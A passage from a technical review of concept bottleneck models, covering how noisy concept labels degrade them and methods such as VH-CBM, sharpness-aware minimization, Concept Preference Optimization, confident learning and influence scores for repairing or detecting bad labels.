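The paper's concept scores are probably areas under the precision-recall curve, although it describes them as areas under the ROC curve. Chance for an ROC score is 0.5, so a score of 0.25 would mean that the model was usually wrong in a systematic way, which is unlikely. *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), gives LaBo an ROC score of 0.66 on CUB. Chance for a precision-recall score equals the share of positive labels, which is about 0.20 on CUB. If the scores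 are of this kind, LaBo's concepts were slightly better than chance.

A model can predict the final label well with poor concepts. On CUB, Label-free CBM had a final score of 0.68 and a concept score of 0.25, compared with 0.69 and 0.91 for the reference CBM. VLG-CBM had much better concepts than Label-free CBM on CUB but a lower final score. On CelebA, all the VLM-based models matched or beat the reference CBM's final score, with much worse concepts.

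The 2026 version of the study also examines how its measures correlate across 75 trained models. Models with more accurate concepts also tended to have concepts that were less mixed up with one another (a rank correlation of 0.86), which qualifies the abstract's statement that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Final-label accuracy is an unreliable guide to how good a model's concepts are. It appeared to rise with concept accuracy on Shapes3d and fall with it on CelebA. It also rose with the study's leakage score, which suggests that some models did well by using information that their concepts were not supposed to carry.

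### Whether newer VLMs make fewer errors

Debole and colleagues did not test larger VLMs, which they thought might label better but would cost more to run. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested a varied set of VLMs, including recent ones, on images from 13 datasets of birds, dogs, cars and other subjects. Some questions were about attributes such as size, colour and shape, and the models recognised some kinds of attribute better than others. They were relatively good at perceiving how something looked and worse at working out its exact category. The VLMs also did worse than models built specifically for such fine distinctions.

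Results on these questions do not translate directly into error rates for concept labels. Some of the questions are multiple-choice, and picking the right colour from several options is harder than confirming or denying one. Yu and colleagues also built their questions from the datasets' existing annotations, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. Still, the uneven results are a reason to check a VLM's labels separately for each concept.

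It is an open question whether the strongest current VLMs make fewer labelling errors than the three that Debole and colleagues tested. Answering it would require repeating their comparison with current models, preferably on photographs whose reference labels someone has checked individually.

### Spreading a few expert labels

*Concepts Worth Having* proposes adding a small number of expert labels rather than waiting for better VLMs. Its method, VH-CBM, uses the VLM's image embeddings but ignores its concept scores. The idea is that images with similar embeddings probably share concepts, even where CLIP's score for a particular concept is wrong.

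An expert first labels the concepts in a few images. For each concept, the researchers then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from the known values around it. The influence of a labelled image with embedding z′ on a new image with embedding z depends on the distance between them:

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

Influence is greatest when the embeddings are identical and fades with distance at a rate set by ρ. The method learns α and ρ from the data. It also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, usually higher for images far from any labelled example. Finally, f learns to predict the final label from these concept predictions, using the whole training set.

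The researchers began with 40 fully labelled images and added labels in five rounds, each equivalent to labelling another 60 images. In each round they drew 95 new images and requested labels only for the concepts about which the model was most uncertain. The total was equivalent to 340 images, or between 0.71% and 7% of the training set. The table shows the F1 score for the concepts:

| Dataset | Share labelled | Best VLM-only CBM | Ordinary CBM, same share | VH-CBM with CLIP | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
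|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Derma is a set of skin-lesion images whose seven "concepts" are really diagnoses, from which the model predicts whether the lesion is malignant.

VH-CBM scored higher than the VLM-only models on every dataset, but on CUB the gain over VLG-CBM was only 0.03. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3, a newer model trained on images alone, raised the CUB score to 0.89, so the method doesn't need a model that understands language. VH-CBM's probabilities were also more trustworthy, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the VLM-only models.

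These results are less impressive than they look. Labeling 340 CUB images still takes about 38,000 labels, because each image has 112 concepts. Much of the benefit also comes from the embeddings and the choice of what to label, rather than from the Gaussian process. A simple linear classifier trained on the same embeddings matched or beat VH-CBM in two of eight comparisons. When VH-CBM's labels were also chosen at random, it was ahead in only four of the eight by the final round.

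Third, CUB is unusually easy for a method that spreads labels between similar images. Saralajew and colleagues point out that all photographs of a species have the same voted labels, so a model that groups photographs by species can copy labels from one photograph to the rest of its group. A random sample of 340 photographs would include most of the 200 species. The same number of labels might be less effective on a dataset whose labels describe individual photographs.

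VH-CBM also does nothing to ensure that a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image. Yan and colleagues address this by using experts' outlines of where each concept appears. During training, they obscure either the outlined region or another part of the same image. The concept's score should fall more when the outlined region is obscured. With concept labels and outlines for only 5% of training images, their model's evidence fell on the right region more often than that of any of the 12 other CBMs they tested. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 3.4 to 29.3 percentage points across six datasets.

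## What wrong labels do to a model if they stay

It can be tempting to leave wrong concept labels in the training data and hope that the model averages them out. Park and colleagues tested how well this works. They treated the labels of CUB and AwA2 as correct, then flipped each concept label, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with a fixed probability. In the main experiments they trained g and f independently on the corrupted labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

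| Labels flipped | CUB concepts | CUB species | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

At a flip rate of 40%, the CUB model identified 4% of birds correctly, although its concept accuracy had fallen by only 11 points. Accuracy also collapsed with other image networks, ending below 2% for both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Models trained sequentially held up better at a flip rate of 20%, with 59.3% accuracy, but fell to 6.1% at 40%.

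Joint training kept 50.1% final accuracy at a flip rate of 40%, but only 57.3% of its concept predictions were right. A model that marked every concept absent would get about 80% of them right, because about a fifth of CUB's concept labels are 1.

### Why small concept errors do so much damage

With clean labels, the independent model's g scored 16.5 points above that 80% baseline. At a flip rate of 40%, it scored 5.4 points above it. By this measure, g had lost about two-thirds of what it learned from clean labels.

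Errors also accumulate across concepts. CUB has 112 concepts, so a concept accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. Similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily make one species look like another.

Because f computes a weighted sum, a mistake in one heavily weighted concept can outweigh several correct ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares a linear f with a predictor that matches the whole set of predicted concepts to a typical pattern for each class. The pattern-matching predictor was more robust when the researchers pushed predicted concepts to the wrong side of 0.5 in a trained model. They suggest this is because no single concept can dominate the match.

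In independent training, f also learns its weights from the corrupted labels. Suppose every mallard has webbed feet and none has red plumage. After 40% of labels are flipped, about 60% of mallard photographs are labelled 1 for webbed feet and about 40% are labelled 1 for red plumage. The difference between the two concepts has shrunk from 100 to 20 percentage points, and f has to estimate it from a few dozen photographs.

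Park and colleagues show the effect on the weights for one species, Le Conte's sparrow. At a flip rate of 20%, its five most important concepts kept roughly the same order. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight and irrelevant concepts had gained large weights, so anyone who read them to learn how the model recognises this sparrow would have been misled.

### The concepts that suffer most

The damage was very uneven, even though every label had the same chance of being flipped. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112 concepts. About 23% of concepts were susceptible. At a flip rate of 40%, the susceptible concepts had an accuracy of 39.6%, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were also susceptible.

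The researchers suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and they also point to rarity. Random flips make a larger share of a rare concept's positive labels wrong. The rarest CUB concepts occur in 10 of the 200 species, or about 5 of every 100 photographs. Flipping 40% of the labels for 100 photographs leaves 3 of the 5 true positives and creates 38 false ones from the other 95, so only 3 of the 41 positive labels are correct. If a concept appears in half of the photographs, 60% of its positive labels are still correct after the same flips.

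Rarity may explain most of the pattern. When positive labels are this unreliable, g does best by predicting "absent" unless the evidence is very strong. It will then be right about nearly all the concepts a species lacks and wrong about many of those it has. This fits both the accuracy of 39.6%, which is worse than guessing, and the susceptible share of 23%, which is close to the share of labels that are 1. It would also explain the overlap with the largest weights, since f identifies a species largely by the concepts it has. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that similar concepts were susceptible in every run, as we would expect if rarity were the cause.

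If this is right, susceptibility is a poor reason to delete a concept. The susceptible concepts are the ones that identify the bird, and the model predicts them well when their labels are correct.

### False final labels do less harm

Park and colleagues also corrupted the final labels by changing each species to a random other one with the same probability. This did little damage on its own, while corrupting only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both.

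They attribute this to f, which as a single linear layer has little capacity to memorise false labels. A two-layer f did slightly worse than the linear one at every noise level they tried, which supports this explanation. Under independent training, g also learns only from concept labels, so false species labels don't affect it.

The method of corrupting the labels probably contributed too. At a rate of 40%, 60% of mallard photographs keep the label "mallard" and the rest are spread over 199 other species, so "mallard" is still by far the most common label for a mallard's concepts. Real mistakes are more likely to involve similar species. If annotators labelled 40% of one sparrow species as another, that one wrong label would be two-thirds as common as the correct one.

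When the rule that links concepts to the final label is already known, f need not be learned. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of puzzle boards that are valid only if every constraint holds. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of the final labels, a CBM with this rule built in was more accurate than either a CBM with a learned f or an ordinary network. A fixed rule protects f from false final labels, but g can still learn false concepts.

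### How much corrections can recover

Correcting every concept at test time cannot fully make up for wrong weights in f, but the shortfall is small until the noise is heavy. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept on CUB, final accuracy was 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, but only 53.1% at 40%.

Correcting a few concepts works well at moderate noise levels if they are the ones with the most uncertain predictions. At a flip rate of 20%, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts per bird raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, above the clean model's 74.3% without corrections. Correcting ten random concepts raised it to only 62.1%. At a flip rate of 40%, correcting ten concepts chosen by uncertainty raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%.

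These simulations assume that the user's corrections are always right. When the researchers introduced wrong corrections, the model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, but the models trained on noisy labels, which most need correcting, lost much more.

### Random flips and real errors

Random flips are convenient because the experimenter knows which labels are false. Lin and colleagues also inject noise to test whether they can remove its effects. But real errors follow patterns. For example, CUB's majority vote can repeat the same wrong label across a whole species.

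Independent flips are much easier to repair than the errors that the original majority vote created or left behind, which would remain however many times the vote was repeated. CUB has about 24 training photographs per species, so if 20% of the labels were flipped at random, repeating the vote would leave only about one in a thousand wrong. If 40% were flipped, about one in six would still be wrong.

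Random flips contradict one another, so they lower concept accuracy. Shared errors need not lower it, because they are consistent enough for the concept predictor g to learn perfectly, and the test labels contain the same errors.

An experiment by Park and colleagues shows that errors shared by all photographs of a species may have little effect on final accuracy. They had ChatGPT label CUB's 112 concepts for each species, so every photograph of a species got the same labels. These labels had a similarity of 21.8% to the originals. (This is probably a measure of overlap between the concepts marked present, since marking everything absent would match about 80% of labels.) A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for the original labels. Flipping 10% of labels at random had reduced accuracy by about three times as much. To identify species, f needs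 labels that differ consistently between species, whether or not the labels are true.

Shared errors can make a model rely on the wrong part of the image. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their small-patch model on the voted labels, its strongest evidence for concepts about the body was near the body in only 18% of cases, compared with 46% when they used the original label for each photograph. The original labels are noisier, and a standard joint CBM trained on them was less accurate than one trained on the voted labels, both on concepts (80.2% against 94.8%) and on species (58.2% against 72.6%). Someone who chose between the two sets by accuracy would therefore pick the voted labels, even though the small-patch model trained on them relied on the wrong part of the image more often.

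Park and colleagues also tested three kinds of noise that were more structured than independent flips. In "grouped" noise, they corrupted labels within a set of related concepts, such as wing colours. In "asymmetric" noise, flipping one concept also changed the next one on the list, and when they corrupted a species label, they always changed it to the next species. Both lowered accuracy about as much as independent flips did, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise levels.

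For the third kind, "correlated" noise, they first changed some species labels and then corrupted concepts only in those photographs. This imitates an annotator who gets a whole photograph wrong. They report that the model was still more uncertain about the concepts most affected, but they don't report how much accuracy it lost. None of the three kinds of noise gives a whole species the same false concept label, so we can learn little from the experiments about the kind of error that CUB is known to have.

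### Blanking doubtful labels

Another option is to leave doubtful labels blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compares missing labels with wrong ones in models trained on data from several organisations, each with its own concepts. The researchers hid or corrupted 30%, 60% or 90% of the concept labels. Corrupting labels did more harm than hiding them, which the researchers attribute to contradictory signals from the false labels. The comparison is less fair at 90%, because swapping that many binary labels mostly teaches the model the opposite of each concept. Leaving labels blank also requires knowing which ones to doubt.

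### Sharpness-aware minimization

Robust training changes how the model learns instead of changing the data. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general training method from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training looks for parameters w with a low loss L. SAM looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε, of size at most ρ:

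min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

At each training step, the algorithm first moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them using that gradient. In the 2020 paper, an image classifier trained this way was still right 77.9% of the time, even though 80% of its training labels had been randomised.

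Correctly labelled examples dominate early training because they are in the majority and agree with one another. Once the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the false labels gain influence. Test accuracy therefore peaks partway through training and then falls.

*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that SAM delays this change. In a linear model, SAM gives more weight to examples that the model already fits, which are mostly correctly labelled. In deep networks, the paper finds that this reweighting contributes very little and that most of the benefit comes from another effect. In a simple two-layer network, that effect acts like a penalty on large activations and large last-layer weights. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident, so correctly labelled examples continue to contribute to the gradient.

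Park and colleagues extend this analysis to a two-layer concept predictor and find a similar penalty. Their derivation is less tidy than the original because the update for one concept's weights also includes terms from the other concepts.

SAM only delays the fitting of false labels. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports that networks trained with SAM also start to fit noisy labels later in training, so early stopping is still necessary.

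For CBMs, the gains were real but small:

| Dataset and flip rate | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 0% | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| CUB, 20% | 50.4 | 54.2 |
| CUB, 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| AwA2, 0% | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| AwA2, 20% | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| AwA2, 40% | 41.9 | 46.5 |

On CUB, SAM added 4.7 points with clean labels, almost as much as its largest gain with noisy ones (5.2 points, at a flip rate of 30%), so it seems to improve the model generally about as much as it protects against noise. With 20% of labels flipped, SAM recovered about 4 of the 24 points lost to the flips. It mainly helped the susceptible concepts. At a flip rate of 40%, it raised their accuracy from 39.6% to 43.7% and hardly changed that of the others.

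Park and colleagues also compared SAM with two established methods for noisy labels, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy. They write that SAM consistently did better, but at a flip rate of 30% it tied with symmetric cross-entropy on final accuracy (26.6% and 27.0%). With the settings used for this comparison, SAM's accuracy at a flip rate of 20% was 50.4%, the same as ordinary training achieved in the main experiment.

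### Concept Preference Optimization

Penaloza and colleagues change the concept loss itself. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. CPO treats the recorded concept labels c as the preferred answer. For the other answer, it draws a set of concepts c′ at random from the probabilities that g currently predicts. The loss is

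L = −E[ log σ( log (π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log (π(c′|x) / π₀(c′|x)) ) ]

Here π(c|x) is the probability that g gives to the labels c for image x, π₀ is a prior guess at those probabilities, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as g gives the recorded labels more probability relative to its own samples. The recorded labels therefore only need to be better than the samples, not necessarily correct.

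In most of the experiments the prior treats all values as equally likely, so it cancels out. The loss for a single concept is then simple. Let p be the probability that g gives to the recorded label. If the sampled value matches the label, the loss is a constant and nothing changes. If it differs, the loss is −log p, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A mismatch has probability 1 − p, so on average CPO multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − p:

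| Probability p given to the recorded label | Size of cross-entropy gradient (1 − p) | Average size of CPO gradient (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that false labels shift the CPO gradient less from its noise-free value than they shift the cross-entropy gradient. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it follows from the CPO gradient never being larger than the cross-entropy gradient. Halving the cross-entropy loss would satisfy the same theorem. The last row of the table also shows that CPO barely reduces the influence of a label to which g gives a very low probability, which is the kind most likely to be false.

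The benefit may come from the other rows. Early in training, g's predictions for most concepts are uncertain, and CPO halves every label's influence on training, including that of false labels. Later, a label's influence fades quickly once g's prediction starts to favour it, so training does less to make g memorise a false label with full confidence.

Whatever the mechanism, the experiments show larger gains than SAM's. On CUB, using jointly trained CBMs, Penaloza and colleagues tried clean labels and two kinds of structured noise. In the first, the flip rate depended on how confident the original annotator had been, from 10% for "definite" labels to 40% for the least certain. In the second, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, for example recording red wings as brown:

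| CUB labels | Final accuracy, cross-entropy | Final accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Noise by annotator confidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| Noise within groups, 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The last row shows that a bird classifier can keep most of its final accuracy while the concepts meant to explain its predictions get much worse. With CPO, final accuracy fell by only 2 points from its clean value, but the concept AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.695, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers assume that the final labels are always correct, and in a joint CBM those labels can shape the concepts directly.

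Two other details suggest that CPO explains only part of the improvement. The researchers found it helpful to replace a random 25% of predicted concepts with the recorded labels when training CPO models, and they do not mention doing the same for the ordinary CBMs. In sequential CBMs, whose concept predictors are not trained on the final labels, CPO raised accuracy on the unaltered CUB labels only from 73.0% to 74.1%. CPO is still practical to try, since it added about 5% to training time.

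### Why robust training does not remove spurious concepts

Both methods work by limiting how closely the model fits labels that contradict the general pattern. A correctly labelled spurious concept has no such labels. In a Waterbirds dataset with "water background" as a concept, every label for water could be true and easy to predict. CPO would then train g to recognise water, just as cross-entropy would. The problem is the weight f gives to water, which it learns from training images where water does predict waterbirds.

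Networks often rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn and neglect others that would work as well. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduces this tendency. They trained ordinary image networks on Waterbirds, then fitted a new last layer to predict the type of bird. The error was 7.8% with SAM and 11.7% without it.

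However, they fitted the new layer on balanced data, in which the background no longer helped to predict the bird. SAM had given the network better information about the birds, but it had also made the network slightly better at recognising the background, with an error of 19.7% instead of 21.8%. In a CBM trained on the original, unbalanced images, a "water background" concept would still help f predict the bird.

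## Finding suspect labels and choosing the repair

CUB has about 1.3 million voted concept labels, too many for anyone to check by hand. Detection methods narrow the search. Some need only the table of labels, while others require training models or paying for an expert's time.

### Contradictory concept profiles

A concept profile is the full row of concept labels for one example. Counting profiles takes a few lines of code and can reveal combinations that should not exist. Saralajew and colleagues show a CUB photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, although the annotator recorded concepts for its body and tail. CUB also records which body parts are visible, so a script could list every case like this. A profile that is possible but rare is weaker evidence of a wrong label, because it may correctly describe an unusual bird.

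Profiles that occur with different final labels are more informative, because they limit how accurate the label predictor f can be. Here is an invented example with four skin lesions and two concepts:

| Lesion | Irregular streaks | Blue-whitish veil | Diagnosis | Best prediction from the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | melanoma | melanoma |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | melanoma | melanoma |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | not melanoma | melanoma (wrong) |
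| 4 | 0 | 0 | not melanoma | not melanoma |

Lesions 1, 2 and 3 have the same profile, so f must give them the same diagnosis. The most accurate choice is melanoma, which is wrong for lesion 3. So no f that uses only these concepts can get more than three of the four lesions right, which is 75% accuracy.

*Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) reports this count for the 1,011 lesions in Derm7pt, using rough set theory, which studies groups of objects that the available attributes cannot distinguish. Of 305 distinct profiles, 50 (16.4%) occurred both with melanoma and with another diagnosis. The other 255 profiles cover 705 lesions, and f could classify all of them correctly. The 50 conflicting profiles cover 306 lesions, and choosing the more common diagnosis for each profile classifies 226 of them correctly. The accuracy ceiling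 is therefore (705 + 226) / 1,011, or 92.1%.

This ceiling applies when f receives the recorded concepts. A CBM gives f predicted concepts, so f can tell apart two lesions with the same recorded profile if g predicts different concepts for them. The paper therefore goes too far in extending the ceiling to every CBM that passes only definite concept values to f. But for new patients, 92.1% may be too high, because each profile covers only about three lesions on average, and a profile that occurs once cannot produce a conflict.

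A conflict can mean that a concept label is wrong. In one Derm7pt pair, a melanoma and a harmless growth called a seborrheic keratosis have the same profile, with hairpin-shaped blood vessels as the only notable feature. In the photographs, the profile seemed to fit the keratosis, but the melanoma appeared to have irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels instead. The researchers want dermatologists to confirm this.

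A conflict can also mean that the concept list is too short. *DermKG* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 skin diseases in its database share all their concepts with at least one other disease, and that the best possible accuracy from the concepts alone was 38.9%. Correcting labels would not separate diseases whose true concepts are identical. Some lesions may also be ambiguous to everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that dermatologists struggled with the same images that neural networks got wrong.

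Nápoles and colleagues try to separate these causes by measuring the share of lesions in each conflicting profile that have the less common diagnosis. They attribute shares below 0.2 to annotation noise and read the average of 0.31 as a sign of real ambiguity. But in a profile with only two lesions, any conflict gives a share of 0.5, even if a single wrong label caused it. Four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list are this small, so someone still has to look at the images to tell the causes apart.

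Profile counts miss consistent errors. For example, many of CUB's voted labels are false for individual photographs, but the labels contain no conflicts because each species has its own profile. Counts are also less useful for long concept lists because few examples will share a profile.

### Differences between subgroups

Another count that needs no trained CBM compares how often annotators recorded a concept in different groups. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, did this for SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs with 48 concepts defined by dermatologists. For each concept they fitted

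log-odds(concept recorded as present) = α_d + β D

where α_d is a separate constant for each disease d, and D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The quantity e^β is the odds ratio between dark and light skin within the same disease, and a value of 1 means no difference.

For erythema, or redness, the odds ratio was 0.17. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators probably missed it. For hyperpigmentation (darkened patches), the odds ratio was 6.2. Part of that difference may be real, because darker skin is more likely to darken after inflammation. Papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

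This method can find a systematic error that affects a whole subgroup, but only if the dataset records the subgroup. It also identifies suspect concepts rather than suspect images.

### Disagreement with a held-out model

The next method, which takes more work, is to train a concept predictor g and look for labels that disagree with its predictions. A network can memorise false labels, so the prediction for each image has to come from a model that did not train on that image. The usual way is to split the data into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, then repeat until every image has a held-out prediction.

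Confident learning, a widely used method of this kind, looks for labels to which the held-out model gives a low probability. If the recorded label for webbed feet is 0 and the model gives webbed feet a probability of 0.95, the recorded label has a "self-confidence" of 0.05. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) computes this score for every label of an example and combines the scores into one, so that a reviewer can start with the lowest-scoring examples.

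Comparing labels with predictions can also reveal false negatives like those VLG-CBM creates when it gives a concept a 0 because the detector never searched for it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sampled concepts that the detector had not searched for but the model scored highly, and found that 72.9% were present. The paper recommends treating these labels as unknown.

The method works poorly when errors are systematic, because the model learns them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. The errors were frequent and systematic, so a model trained on the labels was confident in the wrong ones. The paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

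Li and colleagues tested whether three detectors could find missed erythema in SkinCon. They took 643 photographs without an erythema label, 188 of which had a caption, checked by dermatologists, that mentioned redness. The baseline ignored the image and ranked each photograph by how often SkinCon records erythema for that disease. The model's own uncertainty did no better than chance:

| Method | AUC for finding missed erythema |
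|---|---|
| Disease-only baseline | 0.72 |
| Support for the label, averaged over training | 0.65 |
| Confident learning | 0.63 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.48 |

The comparison may favour the baseline, since dermatologists who recognised a disease might have mentioned redness because they expected it. But the direction of the errors is also worrying, because following confident learning's suggestions would have made the original bias worse. On dark skin, it flagged "erythema present" labels 3.0 to 4.3 times as often as on light skin, and "erythema absent" labels only about half as often.

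### Predictive entropy

The same held-out predictions also give each concept's entropy, at no extra cost. For a predicted probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the prediction becomes certain. Unlike self-confidence, it ignores the recorded label. The table assumes that the recorded label is 1:

| Predicted probability | Self-confidence of the label | Entropy |
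|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The label in the last row is the most suspect, but it has the same entropy as the label in the first row. Looking for high entropy can turn up vague concepts and blurred images, but it misses false labels that the model confidently contradicts or has learned to reproduce.

Park and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in for susceptibility, which they cannot measure without clean labels. Among susceptible concepts, those with higher entropy tended to lose more accuracy, but there was no clear relationship among the rest. Since susceptible concepts may just be rare, this is weak evidence that high entropy indicates bad labels.

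Entropy also mixes uncertainty that more data could reduce with ambiguity in the data itself. Mukherjee (2026) notes in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* that most methods estimate both from the same predictions. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found some unreliable CUB concepts by estimating the reducible kind, but penalising unreliable concepts often reduced performance. Entropy is therefore more useful for choosing which predictions to check than which concepts to delete.

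### Influence scores

An influence score uses a trained model's gradients to estimate how much one training example helps or harms predictions on other examples. It takes more computation than the previous methods because it also requires approximating the inverse of a very large matrix.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, computed these scores for CBMs that predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews from concepts such as food and service. They used two datasets, CEBaB, with 1,755 training reviews, and Yelp, with 2,000. In the main experiment they picked 100 training examples at random, gave them obviously wrong labels, and then set the weight of those examples to zero. The table shows final accuracy in per cent for some of the models:

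| Model and dataset | Original labels | 100 examples mislabelled | Weight of those 100 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CEBaB | 68.13 | 66.13 | 68.11 |
| BERT, CEBaB | 71.28 | 68.78 | 71.29 |
| Llama3.2-3B, CEBaB | 84.35 | 82.27 | 84.32 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Yelp | 85.17 | 83.02 | 85.13 |

Concept accuracy on CEBaB also fell, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and then recovered. The experiment shows that removing the effect of bad examples can restore accuracy, and that losing about 6% of the CEBaB training set did little harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately identify misleading examples, but they already knew which 100 examples they had corrupted and do not report how many of these they could have found using influence scores.

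In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues ranked all the training examples by influence and changed the labels of the three most harmful in each dataset. On CEBaB, the worst example's score moved from −25.4 to −19.7 and the third-worst from −20.3 to −19.3. On Yelp, the three scores shrank by about a third. All six examples were still harmful after relabelling, so false labels may not have been the main reason for their scores. They do not report whether relabelling improved accuracy.

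These scores apply to whole examples, but Hu and colleagues give a formula for the effect of changing a single concept label. Concept labels are usually binary, so the alternative value is known, and we could use the formula to rank every label by how much flipping it should reduce the error on a validation set. Hu and colleagues tested the formula on randomly chosen changes and did not use it to search for errors in this way.

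Influence scores help a reviewer prioritise by identifying false labels that hardly affect predictions and can be ignored. However, the scores depend on the examples used to measure harm. A correct label can look harmful if the validation labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels. The validation set can also be biased. If nearly all its waterbirds are on water, a training photograph of a duck on land may get a bad score because it contradicts the rule that water means waterbird, and dropping the photograph would strengthen that rule.

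### Expert review

An expert can judge things that no score measures, such as whether a concept should affect the diagnosis at all. With a CBM, the expert can start by reading the concept list and the weights f gives to each concept. Enouen and Galhotra give the example of marking "beach" and "grass" as undesired for classifying birds. Reviewing concepts this way takes far less time than checking labels image by image.

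Some irrelevant features are not on the concept list, and experts need help to find them. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) made heatmaps of the image regions that an ordinary network used to diagnose skin lesions. An algorithm grouped similar images and heatmaps, and a person named what each group had in common. These groups showed that the network relied on dark corners, rulers and hairs. Dark corners were much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones, so the network could use them to predict melanoma even though they have nothing to do with the disease. A user could then mark these features as irrelevant, and further training penalised the network for relying on them.

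Li and colleagues point out that a clinician who checks the erythema labels from the photographs may miss the same redness that the annotators missed, because the photographs do not show it.

### Why statistics cannot show that a concept is spurious

A second annotator can find wrong concept labels by checking them against the images, and a statistical method can help choose which images to check. These checks may miss a spurious concept, because its labels may all be correct and its correlation with the final label is real in the training data.

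Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and final labels alone cannot reveal which features are spurious. Their example has two binary features and a binary label. The first feature matches the label in 75% of examples and the second in 85%. Two different explanations produce exactly the same data:

| Explanation | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
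|---|---|---|
| First feature is valid, second is spurious | 75% everywhere | 80% in one place, 90% in another |
| Second feature is valid, first is spurious | 80% in one place, 70% in another | 85% everywhere |

If the two places contribute equally to the dataset and nobody recorded which example came from where, the tables of data are identical, so no calculation on them can determine which explanation is right. The theorem extends this to other datasets. For any process that could have produced the data, another with different spurious features could have produced the same data.

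Methods that seem to find spurious features automatically must therefore rely on an assumption. The researchers tested one such method on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. When the digit's shape was the valid feature and colour was spurious, the method reached 67.2% accuracy on test images where the spurious link had changed. When they swapped the roles of shape and colour, its accuracy fell to 17.8%. A method that also used information about where each training image came from reached 66.4% in the first test and 84.7% in the second.

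Recording the source of each example helps identify spurious features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that differences between sources can expose all the spurious features if the sources differ in enough ways. For a "water background" concept, this would mean comparing photographs from several sites, including some where ducks are often on land.

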